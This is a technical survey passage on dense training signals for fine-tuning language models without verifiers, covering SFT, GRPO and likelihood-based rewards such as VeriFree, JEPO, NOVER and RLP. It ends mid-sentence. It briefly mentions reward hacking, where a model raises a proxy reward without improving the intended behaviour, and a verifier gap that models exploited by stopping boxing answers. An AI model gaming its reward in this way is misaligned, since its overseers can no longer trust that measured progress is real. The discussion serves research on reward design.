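# Dense training signals for fine-tuning language models without verifiers or learned reward models

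## What a training signal must supply, and what makes it dense

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has learned to predict text in general and trains it further for a task or a style of answering. Any fine-tuning method needs a training signal, a quantity that determines which way to change the model's parameters and by how much. For a math problem with a known answer, a program can supply the signal by comparing answers. For most writing, no such program exists. The usual substitute is a second model trained on people's ratings, but ratings are expensive, and for many tasks nobody has collected them. A growing body of work, mostly from 2025 and 2026, tries to do without both the program and the second model. It gets frequent, graded feedback from available material, such as known good text or the probabilities assigned by another model or by the model being trained.

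A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it produces an output by sampling from those probabilities one token at a time. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, call such a distribution over possible actions a policy. They write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and also call the model in training "the policy".

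### Learning from a reference answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$, a known good output from a person or a stronger model. Training raises the probability of each token of the answer by lowering the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens of the reference answer before position $t$. A token to which the policy gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Every token of every reference answer therefore produces its own correction. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, call this signal extremely dense, and it needs neither an answer checker nor ratings.

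The weak point is the prefix $y_{<t}$. During training, the policy always continues the reference answer's prefix, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. In use, there is no reference answer, so the policy continues its own text. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) gave an early description of the resulting problem, later named exposure bias. One wrong token can put the model in a situation that did not occur in training, where it is more likely to go wrong again.

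Their remedy was to choose at random, at each position during training, whether to feed the model the true previous token or one of its own, and to use its own more often as training went on. On image captioning this raised BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Part of that gain may have had little to do with exposure bias, because feeding in random tokens instead of the model's own also raised the score, to 29.2. Feeding the model only its own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2. Bengio and colleagues attributed this drop to the difficulty of learning the task that way. Another likely reason is that the target at each position was still the reference token, which may be a poor continuation once the prefix has changed.

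How much does the mismatch matter for modern models? Jelassi and colleagues point to measurements of entropy, a number for how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v).$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. If a model matched human text perfectly, its average entropy at the $k$-th generated token would stay about level as $k$ grew. In the measurements, it climbs, even for models that predict well on reference prefixes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that behavior that looks robust on curated prefixes may be brittle on self-generated ones.

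Theorists dispute that next-token prediction itself causes the drift. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the drift may come from ordinary failures to learn the distribution well enough, caused by the architecture, the data or the optimization. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that cross-entropy training can avoid amplifying errors entirely when some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. When no setting does, which is surely the realistic case, modified training objectives can reduce the amplification, but there is a limit to how far any efficient algorithm can reduce it.

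Whichever explanation is correct, a reference answer supplies targets only for its own prefixes. Correcting a policy on its own text requires a way to score text that nobody has written before.

### From sampled outputs to an update

An output, or part of one, that training samples from the policy is a rollout. Suppose some procedure gives each rollout $y$ a reward $R(x,y)$. The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. It is not obvious how to differentiate this, since $\theta$ enters only through the chance of sampling each output, and nobody can sum over all possible outputs. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard solution. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient turns into an average over the policy's own samples:

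$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The basic policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE, samples some outputs, computes for each the parameter change that would make it more likely, multiplies that change by the output's reward, and averages the results. When the reward comes from outside the policy, it enters the calculation only as a number, so the scoring procedure can be anything, including a program with no derivatives.

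With rewards between 0 and 1, this recipe raises the probability of every sampled output, though less for bad ones, and the result is very noisy. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output reduces this noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ zero. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it replaces the reward as the weight on each sample's gradient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a positive weight makes the sampled text more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

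*DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses SFT and reinforcement learning in a single form, in which both multiply $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ of each token by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in reinforcement learning, the text comes from the policy and the coefficient comes from the reward. A task with no answer checker and no ratings needs another way to set the coefficient.

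The same paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a very common way of computing it. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts and sets

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. PPO, an older algorithm, computes the baseline with a separate trained network, which is typically about as large as the policy. Basic GRPO gives every token of rollout $i$ the same advantage $A_i$. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, using 64 rollouts per question and rewards from a model trained to score solutions.

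The full objective also limits how much one update can profit from changing a token's probability, and it penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the policy. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order matters. With the reference data as $p$ and the policy as $q$ (the "forward" direction), minimizing it is the same thing as SFT, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show; the policy pays heavily for giving little probability to anything in the data. With the policy as $p$ (the "reverse" direction), the average runs over the policy's own outputs, and it pays for writing what the target distribution considers unlikely.

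GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact for pass/fail rewards. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts pass, the update is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of $\log\pi_\theta$ over the passing and the failing rollouts. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight it is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one passes, and 0 when all pass or all fail. If each rollout passes with probability $p$, the chance of such a silent group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, two groups of eight in three teach nothing. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 math problems, Bay and Yearick put the silent share at 44%.

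*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes two of GRPO's normalizations for their side effects. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a prompt's weight depend on its difficulty. Dividing each rollout's contribution by its length penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, which may partly explain why answers grow longer during this kind of training.

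### Verifiers, learned reward models, and tasks with neither

A verifier is a program or rule that checks whether an output is correct, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or running unit tests on code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using the results of these checks as rewards. Verifiers have gaps too. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models trained with a verifier that also accepted math answers outside the required box gradually stopped boxing their answers.

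A learned reward model is a network trained on human or AI judgments, often pairs of outputs with the better one marked, to give better outputs higher scores. It can then score any number of new outputs. Some versions score the whole output, and others score each reasoning step. This extends training to tasks with no answer key, but the score is a proxy for what people wanted. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that bias and reward hacking (raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure) matter more as training relies more on such proxies.

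Many tasks have neither a verifier nor a learned reward model. An essay has no answer key, and a useful reward model for essays needs judgments from readers who can tell good from bad in the subject. Raw code is a less obvious case. Jelassi and colleagues trained on 40,000 Python samples that came with no instructions saying what each program should do and no tests to check it against. In translation into a language with little written material, each sentence has many acceptable translations, and few bilingual people can rate them.

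All three can still come with some reference text, such as an essay somebody wrote, the next lines of the file, or a modest number of translated sentences. The boundary between verifiable and unverifiable tasks is also less clear than the names suggest. Jelassi and colleagues count translation among their verifiable tasks, but their verifier is the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation and cannot show whether a translation is right.

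### What "dense" means

Writers use "dense" for at least three properties of a signal, and a signal can have one without the others.

One way a training signal can be dense is by giving different tokens different credit. Singh and colleagues point out that basic GRPO penalizes every line of a solution equally, even if the solution sets up the problem correctly and makes a mistake only in the last line. A token-level signal adds to the advantage a term that varies along the output. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it.

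A signal can also be dense in the sense that it gives the whole output a graded score, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.2 for another, where a verifier would give both zero. Such a score may well apply equally to all 500 tokens of an answer. In the last, practical sense, a signal is dense if it yields a usable update from most prompts, instead of leaving most groups of sampled answers with none.

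In this example, a policy is prompted to write a function that counts how often one string occurs inside another, including overlaps. It generates four programs, and all four fail the unit tests. A graded score, such as similarity to a reference program, might give them the values below.

| Rollout | Tests | Graded score | Advantage from tests | Advantage from graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
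| Copies the reference's layout, misses overlaps | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | +1.26 |
| Copies the layout, crashes on an undefined name | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.63 |
| Returns the positions instead of the count | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Takes another approach, fails only on an empty string | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.26 |

The test rewards have mean zero, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The graded scores have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.158, and GRPO makes a full-sized update from them. But the update pushes down hardest on the last program, which most programmers would say is the nearest to working. A score can therefore be dense without being valid, because it can differ for every rollout and still rank them in the wrong order.

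GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. The advantages would be the same if the four scores had been 0.42, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.38. When a verifier gives every rollout the same score, the advantages are all zero. Graded scores almost never tie, so even differences that are pure noise lead to updates of normal size.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) demonstrate both failures in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of length ten, to a given endpoint. The model never found the path, so pass/fail training did not improve it. They then tried two methods that sample continuations to estimate how much each reasoning step changes the chance of success, and credit the step with that change. Both methods are dense by design, but when no continuation succeeds,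 the estimated chance is zero before and after every step, so every step gets zero credit.

Prakash and Buvanesh next estimated the chances with stronger models, which solved about 65% and 85% of these graphs. This made 50 to 60% of the step credits nonzero, but the policy still solved nothing. It often ended up repeating characters until it ran out of room. They suspect that the stronger models were too different from the policy for their credits to help it. Training worked when they mixed in easier graphs, with five branches of length five, and left the pass/fail reward unchanged. This result shows that a nonzero signal can be useless, but it comes from one small model on one artificial task, so it does not show that dense credit fails in general. Outside language models, *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that making rewards denser can even lower the success rate.

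A common summary of validity is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen incorrect one. With three correct outputs and two incorrect ones there are six pairs, and a score that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a lower value means the score tends to rank incorrect outputs above correct ones. Computing the AUC requires correctness labels for at least a sample of outputs. GRPO uses only comparisons within a prompt, so a score that only separates easy prompts from hard ones can have a respectable AUC over a pooled dataset and still be useless for training.

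### Where the information comes from

Yang and colleagues classify rewards by the evidence behind them: human judgments encoded in an evaluator, outcomes from an environment (such as test results), stored references, or statistics of the model itself. Without verifiers and learned reward models, the remaining signals come from reference text, another model, or the policy.

A training signal can use reference text in several ways. It can reward a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, for making a known answer more probable. It can reward a rollout for resembling the reference in wording or in embedding, a vector that a neural network assigns to a text. Feature matching compares the average embedding of many rollouts with that of the reference. All of these methods use evidence from outside the policy, but they share a weakness because one reference covers only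 some of the acceptable answers. This weakness caused problems for the program in the last row of the table.

Another model can supply its own probability for every token the policy writes. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model does this on the policy's own rollouts. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) presents the method as a direct answer to exposure bias, since the corrections fall on prefixes the policy produces. Huang and colleagues caution that the teacher may never have seen such prefixes either, and its probabilities there may be unreliable.

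The policy's own statistics, such as its confidence or the agreement among its rollouts, are the easiest signals to obtain, but they contain no new evidence about which outputs are right. Training on them, called sharpening, moves probability toward outputs the policy already preferred. According to Yang and colleagues, rewarding low entropy helps only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness.

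The network that computes a training signal is not always the source of its information, so classifying a method by that network can be misleading. When the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to a known answer, the policy computes the reward, but the information comes from the answer. Similarly, when a copy of the policy acts as teacher after reading a worked solution that the student, the policy being trained, does not see, the information comes from the solution. Without it, teacher and student would assign identical probabilities to every token, so the signal would be zero everywhere.

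## The probability of known text as a reward

SFT trains a model to imitate a reference answer. The same answer can also be used to grade the reasoning that the policy writes before it. Suppose a prompt asks which value of $c$ gives the circle $x^2-10x+y^2+6y+c=0$ a radius of 1, and the dataset lists the answer, 33. A chain of thought that completes the square and reaches $34-c=1$ makes "33" easy to predict, while one that drops a sign makes some other number likely. The probability that the policy gives to "33" after each chain is therefore a grade for that chain, and nobody has to write a program to check the solution.

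The policy reads the prompt $x$ and samples a chain of thought $z$. The training code discards whatever answer the policy would have given and appends the reference answer $y^\star$, which has $T$ tokens. One pass of the policy over the combined text yields the probability of each reference token given everything before it,

$$p_t = \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, z, y^\star_{<t}),$$

and some function of these $T$ numbers becomes the reward for $z$. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, multiply them, which gives the probability of the whole answer. They call the method VeriFree. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average them. The logarithm of the product, which is the quantity that SFT raises, is another option:

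$$R_{\text{prob}} = \prod_t p_t, \qquad R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t, \qquad R_{\log} = \sum_t \log p_t.$$

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, score a whole group of $G$ chains together, in a method they call JEPO:

$$R_{\text{group}} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z_i)\Big).$$

JEPO averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so one good chain can make up for a bad one. If the reference answer has probability 0.9 after one chain and 0.001 after another, the average of the two logarithms is −3.5, but the JEPO score is −0.8. That is the logarithm of 0.45, the chance of getting the reference answer from a randomly picked chain. JEPO credits each chain with the group's score minus the score the group would have had without it. The good chain gets +6.1 and the bad one −0.7, before a normalization step that limits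 large values.

A tokenizer may merge the last character of the tag that opens the answer with whatever follows it, so the tag can split into different tokens when the reference answer replaces the model's own. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the reasoning chain just before the tag's last character. When they ended it after the full tag instead, training became unstable.

### The two parts of the gradient

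The policy gradient in the previous section assumed a reward that comes from outside the policy. Here the policy computes the reward, so a change in $\theta$ changes both which chains it samples and what each chain earns. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \nabla_\theta\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,R_\theta(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta(z)\big].$$

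The first term is ordinary reinforcement, which raises the probability of chains that earn a high reward. The second term trains the model to produce the reference answer. With the log-probability reward, it equals $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z)$, which is the SFT gradient for the reference answer, conditioned on the policy's own reasoning as well as the prompt. VeriFree multiplies this gradient by $\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z)$, so a chain that gives the reference answer a low probability contributes almost no SFT gradient.

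Zhou and colleagues consider this difference important. Suppose a reasoning chain miscounts and ends with 7 apples, when the reference answer is 6. VeriFree gives this example little weight, but the log-probability version still trains the policy at full strength to write "6" after that reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own conclusions.

A baseline can reduce the noise in the reinforcement term, but it would bias the answer term. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged only when the text is sampled from the policy, because only then does $\nabla\log\pi$ average to zero, and the reference answer is not. VeriFree therefore uses the advantage for the chain and the plain reward for the answer. Yu and colleagues drop the answer term, treat the reward as a fixed number, and apply it to the full rollout, including the policy's own answer.

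VeriFree has a simple relation to an exact-match checker. If only one string counts as correct, the expected reward after a given chain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^\star\}\big] = \pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z),$$

which is the VeriFree reward. Suppose the policy gives the reference answer 30% of the time after some chain. A checker that looks at one sampled answer returns 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. The average is the same, and the noise from sampling the answer is gone, though the noise from sampling the chain remains. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient estimate can only fall. The change also helps with silent groups. Where every sampled answer fails and a checker provides no signal, VeriFree can still separate a chain that gives the answer 8% from one that gives it 2%.

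Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when trained with a separate verifier network. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods tied at about 47%. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.82 between test accuracy and the average probability of the reference answer during training, but two quantities that both rise in one run will usually correlate. Their decision to keep only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens is more informative.

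### When the reference answer is long

The probability of a reference answer is the product of its token probabilities. For a 200-token answer, that product can be tiny after each of three different chains of thought, even when every token is fairly likely.

| Reward | Every token at 0.80 | Every token at 0.82 | All at 0.80 except one at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻²³ |
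| Log-probability | −44.6 | −39.7 | −51.3 |
| Average token probability | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.796 |

A policy that gives each next token a probability of 0.8 predicts the answer very well, yet its chance of writing all 200 tokens exactly is about 4 in 10²⁰. The second chain is clearly better than the first, but their probability rewards differ by less than 10⁻¹⁷, so the update is practically zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, could in principle scale the difference back up, but nearly all the credit would then go to whichever chain happened to have the largest product of token probabilities. The answer term would still vanish, because VeriFree multiplies it by the probability itself.

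The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the difference between the first two chains becomes a usable 4.9. The sum is also very sensitive to single tokens. One improbable token lowers the third chain's score by 6.7, more than the second chain gained by improving all 200 tokens. The average token probability is much less sensitive, since no single token can lower it by more than $1/T$. This is desirable if the token is improbable only because the chain pointed to a synonym, but not if the token is "not", which can reverse the meaning of the text.

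Yu and colleagues chose the average of the token probabilities because their product, the likelihood of the whole answer, is too sensitive to small changes in wording, such as synonyms. In their example, token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of 0.006. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 77,000 non-mathematical questions with no limit on answer length. It scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, compared with 33.5% when they used the product as the reward.

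They also used the reward to rank eight responses per prompt and compared the rankings with human judgments of correctness. This comparison gives the within-prompt AUC, the quantity that matters for GRPO. On general questions, a rule-based checker reached only 0.61 because it rejected correct answers in unexpected forms, and a verifier model trained for the task reached 0.69. The average probability scored higher than both, even when computed by a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. On math questions, the rule-based checker reached 0.95. These figures come from 50 prompts from each of two datasets, and every prompt had both correct and incorrect responses.

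### One comparison of the variants

Each of these methods first appeared with its own data, models and baselines. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared them under the same conditions. They trained two instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. They used four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, have short, checkable answers. Alpaca, which contains general instructions with responses, and NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, have long answers and about 50,000 examples each. All the methods except SFT and JEPO computed each rollout's advantage as its reward minus the mean reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

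On short answers they measured accuracy in two ways, with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and with ordinary sampling. They also reported perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per reference token. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair choice between two tokens. These are the results for the Qwen model:

| Training | MATH accuracy, greedy | MATH accuracy, sampled | MATH perplexity | Proof perplexity | Reasoning tokens on proofs |
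|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Exact-match reward | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | – | – |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | 2.77 | 5 |
| SFT without reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 | 2.77 | 5 |

With greedy decoding, every reward that used the reference answer did about as well on MATH as the exact-match reward. On DeepScaleR, the Llama model did somewhat better with the probability-based rewards, at 31% to 32% against 29%. Qwen scored between 38% and 39% with every method, slightly lower with log-probability than with exact match. Each setting had only two runs, so differences of about a point mean little. JEPO, tested only with groups of four, showed no clear advantage over the plain log-probability reward in greedy accuracy.

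The methods differ much more in perplexity. Under the probability reward, a policy that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 receives almost the same reward as one that gives it zero. Under the log-probability reward, the first receives −4.6 and the second receives negative infinity. Training on log-probability therefore teaches the policy to keep some probability on every plausible answer. This explains why the policy's sampled accuracy is 11 points lower than with the exact-match reward, since it will sometimes sample a wrong answer. The lower accuracy matters if the model will be used with ordinary sampling. Exact-match training can have the opposite problem. On DeepScaleR, it nearly tripled Qwen's accuracy but raised its perplexity from 13 to 35.

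As the arithmetic predicts, the probability reward did not improve perplexity on long answers. On proofs, both models finished with the perplexity they had started with, and on Alpaca the Llama model's perplexity rose from 3.85 to 4.84. The log-probability, its per-token average and JEPO all improved perplexity to the level of SFT, and the average token probability came close. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well everywhere, although the average token probability is not far behind in their results.

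### The shrinking chain of thought

Matching SFT is a weaker result than it sounds, because these runs had turned into SFT. The last column of the table shows that the Qwen model wrote 226 tokens of reasoning before each proof at the start of training. After training with the log-probability reward, it wrote five, which is the length of the formatting alone. The Llama model went from 474 to nine. Once the reasoning is gone, only the SFT term of the gradient has an effect.

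Part of the cause was present before training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems and found that, within a given problem, longer chains tended to have a lower log-probability for the reference answer. The starting models predicted a proof better directly after the question than after several hundred tokens of their own reasoning. Training on comparisons within a prompt therefore favored short chains from the first step. The correlation between length and log-probability was slightly positive when all the proof problems were pooled, so checking only the pooled data would not have revealed the problem.

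On MATH and DeepScaleR, the reasoning also shortened at first under the log-probability reward, but it grew back, presumably because a short final answer depends on the reasoning. With long answers, the reasoning stayed short. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to prevent this with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model and with a penalty for short reasoning. Both kept the reasoning long but made the reference answers less probable. They also tried first training the model to write good answers after its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of SFT.

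They offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. Credit is harder to assign in a long chain, so useful reasoning may need more training to emerge. Or the model may do the equivalent of reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, which would leave little for an explicit chain to add.

Tang and colleagues obtained a better result for JEPO. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on proofs, it gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than SFT did, both after the same number of passes over the data and at the end of training. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs were about ten times longer and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. When Tang and colleagues removed the SFT term from JEPO, progress slowed and then stopped at a worse level. On MATH, by contrast, they had found that a weight between 0 and 0.01 on that term worked best. They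 suggest that a proof's chain of thought tends to be an outline, and that turning an outline into a proof is a separate skill that the reinforcement term does not train.

Both papers judged long answers only by the probability of the stored text. SFT optimizes that measure directly, so it is a hard baseline to beat, and the measure may miss improvements in what the model writes. *NOVER* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) graded the models' own answers instead. It trained Qwen2.5 models on general reasoning questions, social stories, tests of emotional understanding and book translation, mostly with a few thousand examples or fewer per task, and used a Gemini model to judge the open-ended answers. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3%, against 38.9% after SFT and 31.1% before any training. So reasoning can improve results on free-form tasks, at least when an AI model judges the answers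 and the comparison is with SFT on small datasets.

The reward in *NOVER* starts from a modified perplexity,

$$P = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T\,(1+\log|z|)}\sum_t\log p_t\Big),$$

where $|z|$ is the number of reasoning tokens. Chains for the same prompt earn rewards according to their rank, with the lowest $P$ first. *NOVER* describes the extra factor as a correction for length bias, but it favors long chains. If the reference tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a 20-token chain gets $P=1.28$ and a 400-token chain gets 1.15, so the longer one ranks higher although it made the answer no more likely.

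When training used this reward with only a format check, the reasoning grew into long, garbled text in some runs and collapsed to little more than a keyword in others, such as the name of the question's subject area. The full method computes $P$ with a slowly updated copy of the policy, adds a reward for chains that outperform longer ones, and gives no reward to outputs in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues report that training with the full method was stable for more than 200,000 steps.

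*NOVER* scored lower than SFT on one task, with 23.4% against 29.7%. The task uses FANToM, a dataset about who knows what in a conversation. Some of its questions rest on a false premise, such as asking what a character thought of a discussion she was not in the room for. The right response is to decline, but the model seldom did so on its own, which left few good examples to reinforce. The reference answers did decline, but the reward only grades chains the model generates itself, so training could not teach the model to copy this behavior from them.

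### Ordinary text as the reference

Any document can supply reference answers if the answer is defined as the text that comes next. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that use such answers from those that reward a model's confidence in its own outputs, because the text is evidence from outside the model. Such text is also practically unlimited.

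In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT), by Dong and colleagues (2025), the model reasons before predicting the next token and earns a reward if the prediction is right. A fixed rule checks the prediction, so there is no learned reward model to exploit, but the reward is all or nothing. RLPT, by He and colleagues, does something similar with whole segments of text.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the pass/fail reward with a measure of how much the reasoning helped. For a document with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a sampled thought $c$ before position $t$, the reward is

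$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c) - \log\bar p_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The reward is the log-probability of the true next token after the thought, minus its log-probability without any thought under a copy of the model that lags behind. After each training step, the copy's parameters become a weighted average of 99.9% their old values and 0.1% the current model's. The reward is 0.92 if a thought raises the probability of the next token from 0.2 to 0.5, and −0.69 if it lowers the probability to 0.1. Averaged over the true distribution of next tokens, the reward equals the drop in cross-entropy from the thought, which is why the paper calls it information gain. Training updates apply only to the thought's tokens, so there is no SFT term.

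Subtracting the no-thought term has no effect on the update as Hatamizadeh and colleagues define it. RLP samples several thoughts for the same position and subtracts the group's mean reward from each. The no-thought term is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels. Training then compares the thoughts only with each other, and it favors the least harmful one even if all of them make the prediction worse. Hatamizadeh and colleagues credit the lagging copy with guarding against reward hacking, but the cancellation makes it hard to see how it could. *NOVER* omits a similar subtraction on the grounds that GRPO's normalization already makes it unnecessary.

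Yu and colleagues also subtract a no-reasoning score. Here the subtraction can matter because they then set negative results to zero, so every reasoning chain that makes the answer less likely earns the same reward as one that does not change its probability. Leaving out this step lowered TheoremQA accuracy from 55.4% to 52.7%.

Models trained with RLP improved, whatever the subtraction contributes. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on another billion tokens of text, applying the reward at one random position per document. The model's average score on a set of math and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary next-token training on the same text brought it to 30.9%, and they report that RLP stayed ahead even when the ordinary method got 35 times as much data to equalize computation. RPT trailed RLP by nearly 4%. After identical SFT and RLVR, the model trained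 with RLP averaged 42.5%, compared with 39.9% for the one given further ordinary training and 39.3% for the one given neither.

The gains behind those averages were uneven. In mathematics, RLP was only one point ahead of ordinary training before the later stages, at 31.7% against 30.8%. Most of the gap came from the science and general-knowledge tests, where ordinary training had made the model worse. A 12-billion-parameter model rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, a large gain for so little data. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, it rose from 54% to 79%. But standard post-training alone took the same starting model to 74%, so much of the gain may have come from learning to use and present knowledge it already had.

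VR-CLI, which Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata developed for writing long stories, applies the idea to books. The model reasons about what should happen next, and the reward is the relative improvement in the perplexity of the real continuation. Tang and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to using the reinforcement part of their own gradient without the SFT part. The *NOVER* paper notes that VR-CLI uses a separate frozen model for scoring, and that such a scorer and the policy can diverge. An advantage of freezing the scorer is that the policy cannot raise its reward by changing it.

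### Correct answers in other words

Rewarding the probability of a reference text can give little reward to good reasoning that leads to a different valid answer. This affects all but the most constrained questions, and it affects stories too, since a book contains only one of many good continuations. If the reference answer is "8/5" and a flawless chain of thought ends with "so the result is 1.6", the reference may well be improbable after it, so the chain gets little reward. Long answers can differ in approach as well as notation. A chain that outlines a valid proof by induction may make a reference proof by contradiction less probable than vague reasoning would.

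Training with a verifier raises the total probability of all acceptable answers, not specifically that of the listed one. Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 math problems, at least 40% of which a program could not check. Training with the program's verdicts improved accuracy but not the likelihood of the listed answers. JEPO improved both, and it did slightly better than the program-based reward on the uncheckable part of the test set, as graded by the program and an AI judge together. A reward could in principle add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, but someone would have to list them. Zhou and colleagues tried this on a set of math problems, collecting equivalent forms from another model's verified outputs, and accuracy improved slightly. Short mathematical answers have few equivalent forms, however, so the experiment is weak evidence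 about essays.

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, found a way to credit other wordings without listing them. Their reward, CER, scores the answer $a$ that the policy actually generated. It asks how probable the reference is after the kind of reasoning that leads to $a$:

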